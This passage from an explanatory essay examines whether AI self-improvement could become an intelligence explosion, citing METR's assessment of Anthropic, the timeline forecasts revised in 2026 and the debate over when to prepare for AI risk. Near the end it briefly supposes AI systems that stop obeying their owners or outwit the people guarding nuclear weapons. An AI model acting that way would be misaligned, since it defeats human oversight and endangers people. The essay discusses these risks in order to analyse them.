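When λ − β is 0.2, the doubling times form a series with a finite total: 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … ≈ 7.7. With a first doubling of six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under four years. Physical limits would intervene long before that, but the twentieth doubling would already take less than two weeks. The explosion would start slowly, however. The second doubling would take a little over five months, and ordinary variation in research could easily hide the difference from someone who watched only the first two.

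When λ − β is −0.2, the tenth doubling takes about 21 months. Progress never stops, and it might still be very fast by the standards of other industries, but it keeps slowing down. Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion doesn't follow from his premises, because progress could slow down even if machines took over all research on machines.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same condition with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease and similar in role to λ/β in the equation above. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement than the last, and below 1 the effect dies away. The paper adds that an AI system can pass this threshold before anyone notices acceleration, and that progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a system has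 passed the threshold.

### What happens when computing power is limited?

The calculation so far covers only the thinking involved in research. AI researchers, human or artificial, also need computing power to train trial models and test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments and other trial work.

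Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important, so that effort is the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. If AI labour doubles and the number of computers stays the same, effort rises by 41%. That is less than the 59% needed to keep doublings from slowing in the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The loop that was strong enough to explode now slows down, with each doubling taking about 7% longer than the last.

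Computing power could impose a stricter limit. If each idea takes a fixed amount of computing power to test, more AI researchers don't help once the computers are fully used. Research effort then stops rising, and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. But a better researcher may need fewer experiments, by choosing them well, or may get the same answer from a smaller one, in which case labour would partly replace computing power.

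The data don't yet show which picture is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing power quite easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for the fact that as the leading AI models grow, so do the experiments needed to improve them.

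Computing power isn't fixed in practice either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in money that companies can spend on more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power lines take years to build, and shortages of electricity or capital may limit it.

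Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of the work much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" and then a return to the old pace. For example, AI could help write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels now use 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect AI programmer can only double their efficiency. A burst of progress from better kernels would look just like the start of an explosion until the gains ran out.

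### METR's trials with programmers

For a long time, the best experimental evidence suggested that AI hardly helped programmers. Between February and June 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of their own tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks from open-source software projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original programmers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

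METR puts little trust in these figures because the trial was losing the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured, but could not determine from the trial how much larger.

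Companies' own figures err in the other direction. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. More importantly, neither kind of figure measures the whole feedback loop. Programmers can work much faster while the company's models improve at the same rate as before, if programming was not the bottleneck.

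### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, was the first outside study of how fast a leading AI company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work.

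METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI caused most of the ongoing acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If that share applies to the 1.9-fold figure, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first picked up in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of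 life" there.

These numbers are uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or to 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. It could also mean other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Models score close to the maximum on many of the tests, and all of the tests use well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI does best.

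The starting point also matters. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump of that kind might not happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's released models, taken alone, could be read as showing a jump and no other change. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out that reading, but his objection does not apply to dprkay's version, which includes both a jump and a steeper slope.

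Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public and used it. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other AI developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

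The assessment corrected something Anthropic had told the public. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, so "about two" would have been a fairer description.

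### From a doubled pace to a self-sustaining loop

The loop must already involve a lot of AI labour if METR's estimate is right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace. She works for METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. Only the algorithms are advancing faster, so they must be advancing more than twice as fast. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they now have to advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
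2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and there are no extra computers, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is greater still, at perhaps ten times.

Cotra compares this to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff have informally reported that their own work is sped up about twelve times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed, and because Cotra's result depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

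Cotra's calculation also gives a reason to doubt an explosion. If ten times as much labour only doubles the pace, most of the extra labour is wasted, and the next doubling might need another tenfold increase. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound because AI could provide that labour if models keep improving quickly, but her calculation doesn't show that it will.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these questions better than most commentary. He splits the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. METR's evidence persuaded him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the other two less. He rejects the view that computing power alone sets the pace, because labour increased and progress roughly doubled while computing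 power grew no faster than before. But computing power might become the limit later, and he still calls an explosion "far from inevitable". He is more confident of a separate claim, that AI will soon be able to do all AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the whole loop before METR's assessment came out. They call a loop self-sustaining if AI progress keeps accelerating with no further growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They estimate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available. Over ten points, gains of 9% would compound to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, compared with a fourfold increase at 15%.

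On these figures, the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. That gap is not large for a quantity nobody can measure well, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

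Ramez Naam, a technology writer who correctly predicted the fall in the price of solar power, thinks the gap is much wider. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

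### Disagreements over data and over assumptions

Naam charts the loop's strength using the model from Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so the difference between 1.7 and 5 to 10 probably comes mostly from their different inputs. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's data about its own research, where AI did far worse than on standard tests. Cunningham and colleagues started from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people who enjoy using a tool may overrate it.

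Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published in November, is direct evidence against that, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a company can speed up for a while even when λ − β is negative. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would jump and then slow down as the remaining problems got harder. Researchers can't tell from one fast year whether they are seeing this or the start of an explosion, but they could tell from several more years of data or by directly measuring how much extra research each generation of AI makes possible.

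AI companies have much of the data that would settle these points. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outside estimates of progress in algorithms alone range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Anthropic has redacted some of this information, so its researchers may know more about how strong the feedback loop is than anyone who writes about it in public.

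Other disagreements would remain even if everybody had the same data. Mowshowitz and Davidson read the same assessment, in which METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes that the loop may close within a year. Davidson gives METR's finding some weight but thinks a shortage of computing power might still slow progress later, at a higher level of automation. No company has reached that level, so both have to make assumptions about how well AI labour can substitute for experiments.

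They also have to assume which skills matter. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, bases his expectations for AI research on AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. Some AI research is like that, such as making a program run faster, but choosing which idea deserves a month of experiments is not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets increasingly good at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, with much less effect on the rest of the economy. Algorithms would improve explosively in this case, but a superintelligence, as most writers define it, might not follow.

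AI progress could speed up without exploding, an outcome that both sides consider possible but their dispute leaves out. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and he doubts that society could cope. At three times the present pace, ten years of progress would take three years and four months.

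## How soon do forecasters expect it, and how good have forecasts been?

In November 2026, forecasters who follow AI closely gave dates from 2027 to 2040 for AI that can replace human experts. Recent forecasts have mostly turned out too slow, but for half a century before that, researchers tended to expect human-level AI too soon. Most of these forecasts concern something narrower than the singularity itself, such as a test score, a company's revenue or AI that can take over AI research.

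### Sixty years of guesses

In the 95 predictions since 1950 that Armstrong and Sotala collected, and that Brooks cited in 2014, both experts and non-experts usually put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If people in 1960 and in 2000 both answer "in about twenty years", their answer probably has little to do with what they know about machines. Bostrom observed that the expected date had been receding "at a rate of one year per year". He suspected that forecasters find twenty years convenient because it is near enough to attract attention and far enough off to leave room for unknown breakthroughs, and it is also about as long as a forecaster's remaining career.

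Brooks concluded that everybody should relax. Sotala replied in a comment on Brooks's post that human-level AI might come soon or much later, and that "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction". Bensinger, who quotes the exchange in his essay for MIRI, compares Brooks to somebody in 1850 who has seen many flying machines fail. That person could reasonably have doubted that anyone would fly within sixty years, but had no grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. Distinguishing a 50-year wait from a 500-year one requires a good understanding of what is missing, which nobody had for flight in 1850 or for AI in 2014.

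Survey researchers improved on single guesses by asking for timelines, which spread probability over many dates. In 2013, the most cited authors in AI estimated when machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, assuming that science continued without interruption. Bostrom thought this was too confident, and gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would not exist by 2075 or even 2100.

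Katja Grace and colleagues later ran much larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They set a higher standard, which required unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year of survey | Median date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | About 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

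The forecast date at first moved later, as Bostrom would have expected, but between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier. Language models such as ChatGPT had become famous between those two forecasts.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of these changes. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median answer for every task. Yet machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Researchers also gave later dates when Grace's team named a year and asked for the probability than when it named a probability and asked for the year. These surveys are decent evidence that expert opinion was changing, but weak evidence for any particular date.

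### The revisions of November 2026

Forecasters now define their events more carefully, but they don't all predict the same event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean by "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the death of every human. Two people can therefore give very different dates without disagreeing.

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two milestones in its forecasts. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027.

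Its members moved away from that date and then back towards it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of reaching the second milestone before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

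They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much work AI adds, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
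| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that software improvements alone cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's own model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

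These methods rely on overlapping evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Some could underestimate the pace of progress because they leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring. The one based on staff reports could overestimate it if staff overrate their tools.

The February date needs the most caution. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up therefore selects some of the model's most extreme settings. This makes sense if the model is sound and real progress happens to be at the fast end of its range, but not if the model misrepresents the process. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match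 a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

### Cotra's year

Cotra's forecasts deserve attention partly because she came third among more than 400 entrants in AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Even so, she revised her predictions for 2026 within a few weeks. On 14 January, her median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. After a model reached roughly 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is well above her January median and well below her revised guess.

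In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, with no humans needed, by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After February's result she thought 10% was about right after all, although she considered full automation much more likely within three to five years than within one.

METR's assessment of Anthropic points "naively" to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, Cotra wrote in November 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the central calculation from her post, which runs as follows:

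1. AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress. Getting from a modest speed-up to this one took about a year's worth of progress.
2. At the doubled pace, another year's worth takes six months. If it has the same effect as the last, the pace will then double again.
3. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks.
4. Since 6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 12, infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve months.

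Cotra knows that capabilities can't become infinite, because software efficiency has a limit. But she expects that limit to be very far from where AI is now, so the calculation still implies "extreme superintelligence within a year".

The result depends on the assumption in step 2 that each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling instead took one and a half times as much progress as the one before, the next would take nine months, the following one just under seven, and the whole series would add up to three years. If each took twice as much progress as the last, the pace would double once a year, and the calculation would give no date for a singularity. The evidence so far is a single doubling, which fits all three assumptions.

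The forecasts of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, show how hard it is to react correctly to recent data. In August 2025, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that there had been reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 had reached little more than two hours. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not by much. For 2026, Mowshowitz reports, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR's estimate is right, he underestimated the next jump after an expected one had failed to appear.

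Mowshowitz thinks the people whom METR's assessment surprised should have changed their minds earlier. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before the assessment. On his view, some of the many revisions in November were late responses to evidence that was already public.

### How far apart are the forecasters?

Several other people published forecasts that month. Häggström quotes an estimate by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

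| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Extrapolation and a model of AI research |
| Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration is smooth | Shrinking doubling times |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, more likely than not within three | METR's estimate, fed into models of AI development |
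| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | His own judgement of the same evidence |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check |

The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. That is compatible with his 20% estimate, because a good part of the probability before the median can fall within the next few years. The median alone therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks an early explosion is.

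The economist Karthik Tadepalli offers the best objection to the shortest timelines in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He points out that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts in every field, because they think it requires data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's findings should therefore change forecasts of automated AI research much more than forecasts of that later step.

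### Recent forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Todd is on the panel and included his own mistakes.

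| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
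| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst overall, and AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen.

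The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, 28 years earlier, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". After an error this large, it is hard to put much weight on the same profession's late dates for human-level AI.

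Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he assumed the pace would partly return to the old trend. He also misread how test scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, although the gain looks five times as large.

These results don't prove that the next forecasts will also be too slow. Many of the misses have the same cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to several independent ones. Forecasters have also sometimes expected too much. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. Participants in a forecasting survey that year expected 88% by December, but the actual figure was 81%.

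How accurate *AI 2027* has been depends on what one measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by the end of 2025, progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Its revenue forecasts were too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By the group's own estimate, AI's contribution to AI research is now five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that the task lengths in the scenario are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. Comparing individual models, he found that METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Forecasters who have been right about AI's test results can still be badly wrong about how much office work it does.

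### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has kept a longer public record than most of the people he criticises. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up "pretty well", and that when he was wrong he was mostly too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. Language models fit this prediction, since researchers had published the design behind them in June 2017.

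Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it is correct even if the event never happens. In mid-2026, Brooks declared seven more of them correct ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. It was safe to do so for his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also seems right that no robot will be helping elderly people to wash and get out of bed before 2028.

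Brooks grades himself more generously when an event seems to have come earlier than he predicted. He had said that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between any two points they chose in part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to offer this now. Brooks leaves the prediction open because Waymo's staff can step in remotely when a car can't handle a situation. That is a fair point about what companies originally promised, but a stricter judge might count the prediction as wrong.

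Three of Brooks's 2018 predictions concern minds. He expected no AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. He also expected no robot before 2050 to understand its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old does. These are the earliest dates he allowed, so he doesn't necessarily expect a mouse-level AI in 2030. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the tone of his 2014 essay, in which he wrote that it would take spectacular luck to build machines with even a lizard's intentionality within thirty years.

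He added five predictions for the decade to January 2036 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. It is early to judge them, but some already look safer than others:

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly, for special kinds of problem | Open |
| Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States | Holding, though Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May after safety incidents |
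| Robots' hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking robots will be unsafe near people | Holding, though the programs that control robots have improved quickly |
| Researchers will try out new kinds of artificial neuron, with no clear winner | Open |
| Useful language models will explain which data led to their outputs, and will need a lot of machinery to keep them under control | Right about control so far, but his low opinion of the models has aged badly |

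In January 2026, Brooks explained the last prediction by saying that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer and more training doesn't necessarily help. He acknowledged that coding assistants had made real progress, but called coding a narrow field. AI's score on FrontierMath then rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, a level that models would not have reached with answers that only sounded right.

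### From ability to effects

Brooks's robots and electric cars arrived late while Todd's test scores arrived early, probably because Brooks was mostly predicting when products would reach large numbers of people. He warns that research, hype, deployment and change in the wider economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming otherwise. Todd's results fit that warning, since most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

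Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan base a general position on this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and its effects to be transformative, but they argue that the speed of those effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They think AI may automate AI research, but that superintelligence would not necessarily follow.

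The revenue figures are some evidence against them, because customers adopted AI faster than superforecasters expected. Their argument is also weaker for AI companies than for the rest of the economy. A hospital or a court may take years to reorganise around a new system, but an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training. If an intelligence explosion began inside such a company, slow institutions elsewhere would delay many of its benefits but not necessarily the explosion itself.

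## When should preparation start if the date is unknown?

Preparing for dangerous AI is premature only if there will still be time to do it later. Anyone who wants to wait for the first machine with agency is therefore predicting that the preparation will take less time than the danger takes to arrive after that machine appears. This prediction can be wrong even if the machine and the danger are both centuries away.

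### How much time would waiting leave?

Waiting for machines to show basic agency is safe only if serious preparation takes no longer than the gap between the first basic agency and the first machine capable enough to be dangerous. This condition does not depend on when either arrives. If preparation takes ten years and dangerous machines follow agency by five, people who wait will be five years late whether agency arrives in 2030 or 2230.

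Nobody knows G. Purely as an illustration, suppose L is 10 years and G is 20 years, 5 years or 1 year, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares starting preparation when agency appears with starting five years earlier.

| Gap (G) | Probability | Start when agency appears | Start five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.6 | Ready 10 years early | Ready 15 years early |
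| 5 years | 0.3 | 5 years late | Ready just in time |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 9 years late | 4 years late |

Waiting leaves the preparation unfinished 40% of the time, even though the average gap of 13.6 years is longer than the lead time. Starting five years earlier reduces that to 10%.

Early work also has a cost. Suppose that finished preparation would prevent a loss of 100 units, and that starting early costs 5 units more than doing the same work later. The early start makes the difference in 30% of cases, so it is worth 30 units on average and easily justifies the cost. But people who start early may work on the wrong problem. If their work has only a one in ten chance of being useful, its value falls to 3 units and waiting is better. In general, an early start pays if

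q × u × H > C

where q is the chance that the extra years decide whether the preparation is finished in time, u is the chance that early work is useful, H is the loss prevented and C is the extra cost. Waiting also wins if q is zero, which happens if the gap is sure to be long enough, or so short that even an early start would be too late.

The model is crude because it ignores that half-finished preparation may be worth something and that people who wait have to recognise the first agency. The definition of agency matters even more. If functional agency counts, coding agents already have some, so the G years have begun. If only the kind an amoeba has counts, machines could become dangerous long before they have it, which would make G negative, or without ever having it. Either way, waiting would fail however quickly people could prepare.

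### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did. Competing suppliers sell systems of similar ability, the systems improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling program stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but human managers and generals sometimes disobey too, and societies have ways of dealing with coups. Hanson would rely largely on liability insurance to cover harm to bystanders.

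If he is right, people who start early give up two advantages. One is detailed knowledge of how a system works, which people have usually relied on to control it. The other is money, since a fund invested now can pay for more analysis later. At 3% a year after inflation, the fund doubles in about 23 years.

Hanson made a similar argument in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, and said that "building up a field way in advance is crazy". He also worried that early alarm could lead the public to dismiss later, justified warnings as fear-mongering.

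Hanson allows one exception, for AI that arrives suddenly. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 0.5% a year, or about 5% over the next decade, which might justify some work now. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take 200 years, give or take 10%, so the next decade is safe. Hanson thinks the second case is closer to the truth because most innovation in other fields has come in small steps.

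That reasoning holds only if human-level AI is distant and progress towards it is gradual. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Forecasters who follow AI closely now mostly give dates before 2040. If they are right and a research field takes about a decade to build, Hanson's own rule implies building it now. Gradual progress can also be fast, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. Researchers can now study the AI agents that companies sell instead of having to imagine them, although these agents may be a poor guide to much more capable systems.

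The investment argument has a different weakness, because more money does not always get the work done sooner. A larger fund can pay for ten teams at once, which shortens L if they can work in parallel but helps much less if each stage needs the results of the one before. Insurance has a limit too, since no insurer could pay for a disaster that ruined the insurer along with everyone else.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but argues that we can expect to solve the problem. He distinguishes two kinds of unsolved problem. In early 2016, the best electric car travelled 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet build a battery that lasted for 600, engineers knew roughly how to get there. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past,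 so it would be odd to start building cages for one. Agar thinks controlling AI is like the battery problem, because he expects progress in AI to supply the solution.

Agar's main reason is that agency comes in degrees. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't have planned a trip there. Agar expects the first machines with goals of their own to be clumsy too, which will give people many chances to correct them. If a glitch made a cleaning robot ram people, its makers would notice and rewrite the code. A machine that wanted to start a nuclear war would have to outwit the people who guard the weapons, and a clumsy one would fail. Later machines would also keep one another in check. In the model's terms, Agar expects a large G.

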